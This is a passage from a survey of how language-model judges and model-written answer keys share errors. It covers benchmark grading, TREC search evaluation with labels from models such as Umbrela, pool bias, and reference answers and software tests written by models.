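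The panel scored barely higher than its best judge, which scored 71.8 percent alone. On two other sets of 1,000 items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but an evaluator needs the answer key to know which judge is best.

Many of Kohli's items are ambiguous. At least 80 percent of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000, so a "wrong" judge may have chosen the same answer as a large minority of people. Ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes even on those 179 items.

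Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. That comparison favours the humans, because their answers came from the same 100 annotators who supplied the answer key. If most of the annotators made the same mistake, it would count as correct, and any model that avoided it would be marked wrong.

Chen counted all-wrong cases in a larger group of 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, 330 problems had answers from every model, and all 67 models failed on 17 of them. The all-wrong rate was therefore 5.2 percent, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of models predicted 2.3 percent. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 percent.

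Results in *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) suggest that 5.2 percent is too high. Liu had the model Qwen3-235B attempt each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 twelve times, and it solved all but 7 at least once. It therefore solved at least 10 of the 17 problems that every model in Chen's group got wrong, even though that group includes a version of the same model. Chen's best model also scored only 83.6 percent, while Liu's panel of four models scored over 95 percent. Liu's grading program accepted mathematically equivalent answers, and Chen's may have rejected some correct ones. A program that rejects a correct answer usually rejects it from every model, which creates all-wrong cases that pairwise correlations don't predict.

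Chen's result for programming problems is less open to this objection, because Chen kept only problems for which a known correct program passed the tests. All 18 models failed on the same 5 of 63 problems, or 7.9 percent. A simpler prediction of this rate from pairwise correlation was too low by a factor of about three, but with only five cases the factor could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.2.

### Multiple choice and free response

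Chen tested 52 models on 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found none that every model got wrong. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models answer in their own words. Of the 79 questions with a usable answer from every model, all 18 models got 10 wrong (12.7 percent).

Guessing explains much of the difference. If 18 models each pick one of four options at random, the chance that all of them miss is 0.75 to the 18th power, or 0.6 percent. At least one model will almost always pick the right letter, so the question won't count as all-wrong even if none of them could answer it without guessing. A random guess at a free-response question has almost no chance of being right. The options also help a model with partial knowledge, since it can rule some out or detect an error when its calculated answer isn't listed. Among the 11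 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66 percent with the options to 51 percent without them.

Some of the difference between zero and 12.7 percent may come from group size rather than format, because the multiple-choice group was larger. If a tempting wrong option leaves each model with an independent 5 percent chance of answering a question correctly, all the models in a group of 18 will miss it about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for a group of 52.

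The free-response rate also depends on the grading. Five model judges compared each answer with the reference answer, and Chen counted the majority verdict. The all-wrong rate is 3.8 percent if one judge's approval is enough and 24.1 percent if all five must approve. Some questions may also have become unclear without their options. But the 51 questions that Chen left out for lack of complete answers were harder than the rest, so including them would probably have raised the rate.

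Multiple choice makes it less likely that everyone is wrong, but it also leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from. Liu found that four models from different developers all gave the same wrong answer on 0.4 percent of the MATH-500 problems, which have free-form answers, 3.0 percent of the GPQA questions and 14.3 percent of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of general knowledge. The MMLU-Pro figure looks doubtful because Liu's whole panel got 46 percent right on that test, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four models, got 85 percent in Chen's test. If Liu's program misread many of the answers, some of these shared errors aren't real.

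Letting models decline to answer can change whether their errors match more or less often than chance. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) had models choose the better of two job applicants. When the models could decline to choose, their wrong decisions matched less often than random decisions would. When they had to choose, the wrong decisions of three strong models matched more than 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random decisions.

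Models can also share a preference for certain answer letters. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and found that GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave D as their most common answer only about 15 percent of the time, whichever answer was placed there. Shuffling also lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50 to 29 percent, though 48 questions are too few for a precise estimate. Some of the agreement between models on multiple-choice tests may therefore come from shared letter preferences.

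### What the studies mean by correlation

Several of these papers report "correlated errors" but measure different things. Suppose two models each miss 200 of 1,000 questions and, when both miss a question, give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, as the average pair did on Helm. The table compares independent errors with errors that have Kohli's average correlation.

| | Errors independent | Errors correlated at 0.39 |
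|---|---|---|
| Questions both models miss | 40 | 102 |
| Questions with the same wrong answer from both | 24 | 61 |
| The same, as a share of questions that at least one model misses | 7% | 21% |

Kim and colleagues' main measure is 60 percent in both columns. It covers only the questions that both models get wrong, so it doesn't measure how often that happens. Kohli's correlation depends on which questions the models miss, but not on which wrong answers they give. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, start from the quantity in the last row, which depends on both the questions missed and the wrong answers given. It equals the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is (11 or 34 percent here) multiplied by the chance that their wrong answers match. They then correct it for the matches expected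 by chance.

Two standard measures of correlation can differ widely on the same answers. Chen's MATH-500 results have an average correlation of 0.53 when each answer is scored as right or wrong. The average is 0.78 under the *tetrachoric* method, which assumes that right and wrong are the two sides of a cut-off on a hidden continuous scale and estimates the correlation on that scale. Chen's prediction formula requires the 0.78 figure. An earlier version of the analysis used 0.53, which made all-wrong cases appear 32 times as common as predicted instead of 2.5 times.

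When the answers are ratings or probabilities, researchers correlate the sizes of the errors. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, subtracted a human rating from each, and found an average correlation of about 0.65 between models. Any mistake in the human rating enters both models' errors, which raises the correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts of real events with the outcomes instead of human ratings, and reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models.

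Ding's correlations, which range from 0.20 to 0.59, instead measure how well a model's agreement with itself predicts whether it is right. Here, a higher number strengthens the case for relying on agreement.

### Models from different families

Evaluators often try to avoid shared errors by combining models from different developers. Three of the studies compare how strongly models' right-or-wrong marks correlate within a model family and across families.

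| Study and material | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Models from different families are less correlated than models from the same family in every comparison, but the difference is small. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel from the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to miss the same items.

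Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, which used 15 open models from five families and five sets of claims, helps explain why the lower correlation barely reduced false agreement. Two families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average, so a fairer comparison leaves them out. In that comparison, false agreement due to correlation fell from 4.9 to 3.8 percent of false claims, while the false agreement expected by chance, given the models' error rates, stayed about the same, at 4.9 and 5.1 percent. Total false agreement therefore fell by only about one percentage point, and among models of similar size even that difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

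Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5 to 29 percent. An evaluator who can test a few pairs on labelled claims will learn more from the results than from knowing who developed the models. These figures come from the models' internal activations, so model family could affect written verdicts differently.

Tieman and Markou looked for a better guide than the developer's name. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together, adjusting for length and for the characters used. Answers built in similar ways compress better together. Pairs of models whose answers were built differently shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. In five-model panels chosen for this kind of difference, the majority vote was wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for other panels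 of equally accurate models. The method needs no answer key, but it removed only about a tenth of the wrong answers.

### How much agreement is worth

Agreement is a useful sign of correctness in most of these studies. Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9 percent of the 319 items on which they were unanimous, compared with 63.1 percent of those on which they split. If the judges had erred independently, they would have been right on more than 99.9 percent of the unanimous items. An evaluator is therefore right to trust unanimous verdicts more than split ones, but one who treats unanimous verdicts as settled will accept an error in about one item out of eleven.

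Liu's results are the most favourable to agreement between models. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve candidate answers to each problem, and Liu compared ways of choosing among them. Choosing the most common answer in a panel of four models from different developers, rather than the most common of Qwen's own twelve, raised accuracy from 65.4 to 72.6 percent on 674 olympiad mathematics problems and from 95.2 to 96.6 percent on MATH-500. On GPQA the gain was 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. Liu's grading is doubtful, but it affects both methods, so it is less of a problem for this comparison than for the counts of shared errors.

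*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tests whether a single model gives the same answer when the question changes form. The researchers took 200 questions from each of four finance tests and varied them in up to ten ways, such as by rewording or translating them or reordering the options. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the versions, and the researchers scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1.

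| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

The first row contains 60 percent of the errors because it contains 90 percent of the results. Its error rate is about a sixth of the second row's. Accepting only consistent answers would cut the error rate by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 percent. In 78 percent of the remaining errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question, so asking again wouldn't help.

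Asking the other model would help less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. Both models gave a consistent wrong answer on 159 of the 4,264 items they both answered, whereas independent errors would produce about 45 such cases. Many of these items are variants of the same question, so the 159 cases may come from far fewer questions.

Ding's study shows how much the value of agreement can vary between models. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course asked models of the GPT-4.1 family questions from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition. They repeated each question 50 times, collecting 265,000 answers in total. In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the most common answer was more likely to be right when more of the 50 answers matched it.

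For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, though, agreement barely predicted accuracy. At least 80 percent of its answers agreed in 77 percent of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 48 percent of those, compared with 52 percent overall. Agreement was more informative for GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step, with error rates of 28 percent at high agreement and 42 percent overall. These models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models now, but a small test of three Claude models gave a similar result. The largest, Claude Opus 4.7, gave the most consistent answers but was not the most accurate.

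Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with the Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of them, and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of those 15, about twice as many as expected by chance. Because the samples are small, the comparison supports the larger counts but adds little precision.

Unanimous answers are less reliable on harder questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that between 13 and 22 percent of unanimous answers were wrong on three sets of medical questions. On a fourth set, of expert difficulty, 29 percent of questions still received a unanimous answer, and 79 percent of those answers were wrong. An evaluator who used the easier questions to estimate the reliability of unanimous answers would have badly overestimated it for the hard ones.

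### Faulty keys and everyday tasks

All of these counts assume that the answer key is right. When it isn't, every model that gives the correct answer appears to make the same mistake. Ding mentions a GPQA question where the listed answer is B but all four models compared answered D. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked 152 apparent failures on three public physics benchmarks and blamed the benchmark or its grading for 148 of them. Accurate models make few mistakes of their own, so faulty items make up a larger part of their apparent errors. This could partly explain why Kim and colleagues found that shared errors rise with accuracy.

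Benchmark questions also tend to have short answers that a program can check, unlike much of the work that people give to model judges. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) tested a task closer to everyday use. Three models read 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions with school students and classified what had gone wrong for the student. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.78 but agreed with the reference labels at only 0.52 to 0.60.

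Two human raters had produced those labels by discussing their differences. Their agreement before the discussion was only about 0.59, roughly the same as the models' agreement with the final labels. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable readings of an unclear excerpt. But the models agreed with one another on those readings much more than the two raters did, so the models' labels alone would have made the task look clearer than it was.

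## Search evaluation, where whole fields of systems have been re-ranked

Search research has the longest record of scoring the same systems twice, once against a baseline drawn from the systems themselves and once against human judgments. TREC has run every year since 1991, and its website provides the ranked lists that participants submitted. Researchers can apply a new scoring method to a past year's lists and see which systems change rank.

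Most of them compare the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If the rankings disagree about a share *d* of all pairs of systems, then τ = 1 − 2*d*, so a τ of 0.84 means 8 percent of pairs change order.

### Pooling and the systems it penalises

A typical TREC search task has a fixed collection, often of half a million documents or more, and about 50 topics, each describing what a searcher wants to know. Every participating system returns a ranked list for each topic, usually of up to 1,000 documents. The top 100 or so documents from each list usually form the pool, which an assessor, normally the person who wrote the topic, judges for relevance. The organisers then score each list by how many relevant documents it contains and how near the top they are, counting unjudged documents as irrelevant.

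Suppose a participating system has six relevant documents in its top ten. A later system has eight, but three of them are documents that no participant retrieved, so no assessor read them. The later system gets credit for only five and ranks below the older one. Search researchers call this *pool bias*.

In 1998 Zobel tested how much harm incomplete pools do by removing each system's contributions and scoring again, as if that system had never taken part. Makary (2017), in *Using Supervised Machine Learning to Automatically Build Relevance Judgments*, summarises the outcome: the pools contained only 50 to 70 percent of the relevant documents, particularly on topics with many of them, but the rankings were still reliable. Missing judgments do little harm to a ranking if all the systems lose about equally from them. In 2007 Buckley and colleagues examined when that stops being true. The risk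 is greatest for a system that searches in a new way, because it returns more unjudged documents.

Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, ran a similar removal test on 11 current systems from six families, using pools that a language model had labelled. On a collection of COVID-19 research, treating documents that only one family had found as irrelevant lowered scores by up to 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ten pairs of systems changed order. On questions answered from Wikipedia, no pairs changed order, because the families had retrieved much the same documents.

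Rank1, a recent family of ranking models that reason before rating a document, shows how uncertain a new system's score can be. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) ran one Rank1 model on the 2021 TREC topics. Assessors had judged only 76 percent of its top-ten results, compared with 97 percent for RankLLaMA, an older model. Rank1 also scored lower, at 0.272 against RankLLaMA's 0.339. Some of that gap is probably pool bias, but nobody can tell how much without judging the unjudged documents.

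### Popularity in place of performance

Pooling still relies on people to decide which documents are relevant. In *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan (2001) tried to rank systems without human judgments. Ellen Voorhees had shown in 1998 that assessors often disagree about which documents are relevant, but that the ranking of systems hardly depends on whose judgments the organisers use. Soboroff wondered how close to random the judgments could get before the ranking became unreliable.

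The method merges the systems' top results into a pool, draws documents from it at random and marks them as relevant. It then scores every system against these random labels, repeats the draw 50 times and averages the scores. In the most effective version, a document that several systems returned goes into the pool several times. Although no one reads the documents, the resulting rankings correlated with the official ones in five TREC campaigns, with τ between 0.39 and 0.52. They placed the poor and middling systems roughly correctly but ranked the best systems among the worst.

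The explanation came two years later from Aslam and Savell, in *On the Effectiveness of Evaluating Retrieval Systems*. They measured the similarity of two systems as the number of documents that both returned, divided by the number that at least one returned:

similarity(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Aslam and Savell then scored each system by its average similarity to all the others. This score uses no information about relevance, but it correlated at 0.92 to 0.98 with the scores from random labels and predicted the official rankings about as well as they did (τ from 0.40 to 0.58). They concluded that the random labels had measured the systems' "popularity" instead of their "performance".

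This happens because the pool contains duplicates. If the organisers draw 10 percent of the entries at random, a document that one system returned has a 10 percent chance of counting as relevant. The chance is about 27 percent for a document that three systems returned, and 69 percent for one that eleven returned. Soboroff later found that in the 1999 campaign, TREC-8, an irrelevant document in the pool came from three systems on average and a relevant one from eleven. Random labels therefore fall mostly on documents that many systems returned, and those are more often relevant. The method can't distinguish a system that finds relevant documents the others miss from one that returns irrelevant documents the others leave out.

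Documents that many systems return are nevertheless more likely to be relevant. Sakai and Lin (2010), in *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Assessments*, found this in all five collections they checked, two from TREC and three from its Japanese counterpart NTCIR. A simple method, which counted how many systems returned each document and marked the top 30 percent as relevant, predicted the official ranking as well as any of the more elaborate methods. Its average τ was 0.73, with 0.56 and 0.64 on the TREC collections and 0.80 to 0.86 on the NTCIR ones.

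NTCIR shows its assessors the most popular documents first, which may have biased the human labels towards popularity. Sakai and Lin leave that question open. They didn't see the best systems ranked at the bottom, and suggest that these campaigns may have had no truly novel systems. They wanted only a rough forecast of the ranking, so that NTCIR participants could start follow-up experiments while the assessors worked, which had taken four months in one campaign.

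Hauff, Hiemstra and colleagues, in *A Case for Automatic System Evaluation*, applied the random-label method to 16 TREC data sets. The method ranked the truly best system 113th of 129 on TREC-8 but first of 66 on a 2007 genomics task. The τ for the whole ranking was almost the same, at 0.54 and 0.56, so it did not reveal that one of the rankings was useless for finding the best system.

Hauff and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to human help. People helped produce the best entries in the older campaigns, for example by reordering results by hand, which made those entries unlike the others. Human help can't be the whole explanation, because the best system in each of three campaigns from 2004 to 2006 was fully automatic, and the method still ranked those systems 30th of 70, 32nd of 58 and 20th of 80.

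### The dispute over labels written by a language model

A language model can judge relevance from the documents' text, which a random draw ignores. At TREC 2024, organisers used both human assessors and Umbrela, which prompts GPT-4o to grade how well a passage answers a query, on a task with 75 submitted runs (a run is one system's set of ranked lists). Upadhyay and colleagues found a τ of 0.89 between the rankings of runs produced by the two sets of labels and concluded that Umbrela's labels "can replace fully manual judgments".

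Clarke and Dietz (2024) reject that conclusion in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They point out that Faggioli and colleagues obtained a τ of 0.86 in 2023, with the older GPT-3.5 on another TREC task, and advised against replacing assessors because such a figure might hide biases.

Clarke and Dietz also recalculated τ for the better systems alone, because very weak systems are easy to tell apart from the rest and so raise the correlation. Without the bottom 15 systems, τ was 0.84 for the remaining 60. Among the top 20 it was only 0.51, meaning that Umbrela's labels reversed 24 percent of pairs. Pairs within the top 20 make up only 11 percent of the pairs among the top 60, but about a third of the reversals. The system ranked first by Umbrela's labels was fifth by the human labels, and the system ranked first by the human labels was sixth by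 Umbrela's.

The 0.51 is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. Assessors judged only 27 queries, and when systems are close together, any noisy measure will reverse many pairs. A second team of human assessors might reverse many too. We can't attribute the reversals to the model without knowing how well two human teams agree about the same 20 systems. Clarke and Dietz accept that noise may explain some of the reversals, but argue that anyone who wants to drop human judgments must show that the replacement works where researchers look for progress.

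A run called uwc1 came fifth under Umbrela's labels and 28th under the human ones. Noise is a less likely explanation for this gap, because a participating team designed the run to exploit automatic grading. The team collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a model compare the best ones in pairs. The team didn't use Umbrela's prompt, so keeping that prompt secret would not have prevented this.

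Another run from the same team, uwc2, used a language model to reorder the task's standard baseline results. It rose from ninth to fourth place by human labels and from seventh to third by Umbrela's, so using a model to rank documents can be a real improvement. Both runs scored well under Umbrela's labels, and someone without the human labels could not have told which one deserved to.

The best evidence for model labels comes from Microsoft's search engine Bing. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes how engineers there chose a prompt whose labels matched feedback from the people who had made the searches. Measured against that feedback, the model labelled documents more accurately than hired human labellers. Microsoft has this independent feedback, and its trained assessors regularly check the labels. An evaluation that drops its assessors has neither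 safeguard.

### When every system re-ranks with the labelling model

Relevance assessors and search engines both decide whether a document is relevant. Soboroff concludes that anyone who trusted a model as an assessor would use it as the search system. Dietz and colleagues illustrate this circularity with BM25, a long-established formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain. If BM25's top ten documents defined relevance, BM25 would score 100 percent.

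The circular experiment described earlier re-sorted every system's results by Umbrela's labels and scored them against the same labels, which simulates what would happen if everyone used the labelling model this way. The τ values Clarke and Dietz report for it show where in the ranking the disagreement lies.

| Systems compared | τ with the human ranking, original results | τ after re-ranking with Umbrela |
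|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

A τ of −0.40 among five systems means that seven of the ten pairs are in the wrong order. Chance could produce that with so few systems and 27 queries, so the drop from 0.84 to 0.63 over 60 systems is the stronger result. The re-ranking made little difference among the top 20 systems, because agreement there was already poor. Most of the new disagreement involves lower-ranked systems, which the original labels had ordered well.

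Re-ranking also improved the systems' scores on the human labels, so developers have a good reason to do it even if they don't care about the leaderboard. But the leaderboard score no longer measures how well a system orders its results, since every system orders them exactly as the key does. The remaining differences in score come from which documents each system retrieved. Re-ranking therefore let twelve systems score above 0.95 against the key while scoring only about 0.7 on the human labels.

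The simulation is an extreme case because every system used the same labels that later served as the key. If participants ran the model themselves, they would get slightly different labels, and some would not run it at all. Soboroff also allows an exception to his objection when the model that produces the key has more information than the systems being evaluated, for instance because it learned from human judgments on the same topics.

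### Rankers as judges

Balog and colleagues tested whether model judges favour search systems that also use language models. The most useful rankings in their test were artificial. They sorted the top 100 results of a BM25 search by the human labels, which gives the best possible order by those labels. They then degraded this ranking in controlled ways, such as by swapping the two best results with the two worst. Gemini models judged these rankings alongside those of ordinary *re-rankers*, programs that reorder the results of an initial search. The table shows scores on the 2019 topics by NDCG, which reaches 1 when the most relevant documents come first.

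| Ranking | Human labels | Labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal order by the human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| The same, with the two best and two worst results exchanged | 0.713 | 0.783 |
| Re-ranker using Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| RankT5, a re-ranker trained on search data | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| BM25 alone | 0.506 | 0.712 |

The ideal ranking scores far above every re-ranker by the human labels, but below both re-rankers in the table by Gemini's labels. The judge ordered the artificial rankings reasonably well among themselves, with a τ of 0.60 on the 2019 topics and 0.87 on the 2020 topics. Adding the re-rankers and BM25 to the comparison lowered τ to 0.08 and 0.14.

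Balog and colleagues treat the human labels as correct and conclude that the judge is strongly biased towards re-rankers built on language models. But the ideal ranking was built from the same human labels used to score it, so that comparison is circular too, and any mistake in the labels counts in the ideal ranking's favour. The experiment shows that the judge and the re-rankers assess relevance in similar ways that differ from the assessors'. To find out how often the assessors were right, someone would have to judge the disputed documents again without knowing where each ranker had placed them.

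The writing style of the documents doesn't seem to be the cause. When Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the documents, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the ideal ranking about the same score as before (0.868 instead of 0.883 on the 2019 topics). But they tested only this pair of models, and experiments outside search have often found that model judges prefer text written by models from their own family.

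Meng and colleagues used eight re-rankers from three families as relevance judges. They turned the re-rankers' ratings into relevance labels, for example by counting every document above a certain rating as relevant. On the runs that research groups submitted to TREC from 2019 to 2023, these labels matched or beat Umbrela's in roughly 40 to 50 percent of comparisons. On the 2022 runs, one Rank1 model reached a τ of 0.94 with the human ranking, while Umbrela reached 0.91.

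The same judges did much worse at ranking themselves. Meng and colleagues had each judge score nine systems, namely BM25 alone and BM25 followed by each of the eight re-rankers. Every judge tended to give its own results the highest score and its family's the next highest. The smaller RankLLaMA model ranked itself first and the larger one second, and the larger model did the reverse.

A re-ranker is almost bound to score well against its own labels, because it sorts documents by its own rating and so places everything it would label relevant above everything it would label irrelevant. When either RankLLaMA or monoT5 supplied the labels, the other family also scored well above Rank1, which sometimes scored close to plain BM25. Both families rate a document directly, without the written reasoning that Rank1 uses.

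A judge can therefore agree closely with people about a whole field of submitted systems and still be unfit to compare itself with a rival. Dietz and colleagues describe a related weakness in the usual validation, which tests model judges on systems from when the collection was made, although researchers want to use the judges on future systems.

### Why the errors gather at the top

Small errors matter most when systems have similar scores. The twelve systems that scored above 0.95 in the simulation span only 0.04 on the human scale. An error of a few hundredths can completely reorder them, but it can't move a system from the bottom of the field to the top.

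The best systems tend to do something others don't, and an answer key made from the field's own results gives them too little credit for it. The errors therefore tend to count against the best systems, whereas closeness between systems alone would produce errors in both directions. Pooling leaves the results that only the best systems find unjudged, and random labels rarely fall on those results. A model-written key has a similar effect, because any system more accurate than the model loses marks.

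Meanwhile, the systems that share the answer key's errors are often already near the top. A model good enough to write labels is also a good ranker, so systems that use it perform well and also get undeserved credit for the errors they share with the key. One contender for first place is then scored too low and another too high, which in theory can reverse their ranking.

Averages over the whole field hide all of this. Sakai and Lin also used a version of τ that gives more weight to the top ranks. Although they saw no serious underrating of the best systems, their counting method's average agreement fell from 0.73 to 0.58 on this measure.

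### Filling the gaps in a pool

Several research groups now use model labels to repair or extend human-judged pools. Nelson and colleagues at JPMorganChase have GPT-4.1 judge every document the competing systems retrieve. When a new system is added, the model judges only the documents no earlier system returned, so all of the new system's results are judged. On four public benchmarks, this took about a third as many judgments as evaluating every system separately.

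The rankings correlated with those from human labels at 0.69 to 0.95 (on Spearman's measure, which usually gives higher values than τ). The two sets of labels disagreed about 27 pairs of systems, and in 20 of these the human ranking was uncertain, because a different sample of queries could have reversed it. Nelson and colleagues add that their method removed all 19 reversals found in the removal test described earlier. That is true by construction, because they counted those reversals against the complete set of model labels. The result shows that the method filled the gaps in the labels, but not that the labels it added are right.

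*Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (Otero and Parapar, 2026) uses human assessors for the most important documents, the top three results of each system. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, labels the rest of the top ten. The table shows how well each set of labels reproduced the official conclusions about which systems differ significantly, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Labels used | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | TREC-8 |
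|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels for the top three results only | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Plus model labels, without examples | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Plus model labels, with three relevant documents as examples | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Plus model labels, guided by a description of what the assessors found relevant | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Without guidance, the model's labels were worse than leaving the gaps open. When the model could learn from the assessors' decisions, its labels helped a good deal on the two newer collections, which consist of short passages. On TREC-8, which has long documents, the human labels alone were still better. The labelling model, Llama 3.1 8B, dates from 2024, and a stronger one might change that. Otero and Parapar expect the human labels at the top to limit circularity as well, but they tested only runs from 1999, 2019 and 2020, none of which could have used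 the labelling model.

Missing judgments are an even larger problem for recommender systems, which suggest items such as films or books. Evaluators usually know only which items a user rated, and count every other suggestion as a failure. People rate popular items more often, so this rule favours systems that recommend them. Otero (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, had a language model label the unrated suggestions from 31 recommenders, and compared the recommenders' ranking by quality with their ranking by the popularity of their suggestions.

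On a large film collection, τ between the two rankings fell by about 0.2 when the model saw both the user's past ratings and a written summary of the user's tastes. When the model saw only the past ratings, τ changed little and on one measure rose slightly. On a catalogue of 10,000 popular books, model labels raised τ by up to 0.18 on one quality measure, because every missing label they filled in was for a well-known book. The fall on the film collection doesn't prove that the new ranking is more accurate, because nobody asked the users whether they would have liked the unrated films.

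## Experiments with models as graders and as authors of the reference

In the search experiments, a model's relevance labels replaced an assessor's. Outside search, researchers have kept the answers or programs fixed and changed only who graded them or who wrote the reference. Their results show where a model's mistakes affect the grades.

### Grading with and without a reference

For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each question. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older public test, and had six language models answer all 200. Three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses as right or wrong. Five of the six models then graded the same responses with no reference, with an answer the grading model had written itself, or with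 the human-written answer.

The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the annotators when it had to pick the correct response from a pair, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| The human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

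Giving GPT-4o a reference it had written itself improved its grading on questions it had answered correctly and worsened it on questions it had got wrong. It had answered about 70 percent of the questions correctly, so an average over all of them would partly hide the harm. The other four judges also graded much worse on questions they had got wrong, unless they had the human-written answer. With that answer, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better than GPT-4o could without one.

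To test wrong references, the researchers changed the human-written answers to reach a false result while keeping their style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' agreement with the annotators was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with the correct one and 0.21 with the altered one. A reference taken from a different question did not lower agreement (0.50). The altered answers mostly made judges reject correct responses, although a judge sometimes detected the mistake and overrode the reference.

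Shared mistakes explain little of the gain. The annotators saw the human-written answers, so a judge given the same answers could have agreed with them by repeating the same mistakes, but GPT-4o's own answers raised agreement to 0.61 once people had confirmed that they were correct. A model can write a usable reference if someone checks it. Unchecked references carry a large risk of error. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's original references, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they reviewed were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

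GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models can answer more of these questions. The weakness then appears on harder questions, which evaluators need in order to tell the newest models apart.

Model judges with a good reference can grade professional work well. *VADE* (2026) compares a model judge's rulings on 60 finance and law answers with those of two human reviewers. The judge and reviewers agreed on 96.7 percent of items and 81.7 percent of whole answers, which pass only if every item does. Of the 51 items the reviewers failed, the judge also failed 38. The reviewers used the same reference analysis as the judge, so the comparison tests the grading but not the reference.

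### Tests that models write for their own programs

A software test is also a reference, because it runs a program on some input and compares the output with an expected result. If one model writes both the program and the test, both can contain the same misunderstanding. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of 100 euros or more, but the program applies it only above 100. A model that reads the program before writing the test may set the full price as the expected result for an order of exactly 100 euros, in which case the faulty program passes.

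*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) examines whether models' tests catch fewer faults when the models write them after faulty code. Five models each wrote ten programs for every task in three public benchmarks. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave wrong results, and for each task chose the one that failed the fewest of the benchmark's own tests. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code caught about 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests they wrote before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

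Both rates are low partly because the researchers selected faults that are hard to expose. Even so, the rate fell by almost half when the model read the code before writing the tests. Writing the tests first prevents the model from copying a fault from the program into the tests, but the model can still misread the task in the same way when writing each.

A test can miss a fault because its input doesn't trigger the fault or because its expected output is wrong. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) suggests wrong expected outputs are a large part of the problem. Even with fault-triggering inputs and an explicit description of the intended behaviour, the tests caught at most about 30 percent of the faults.

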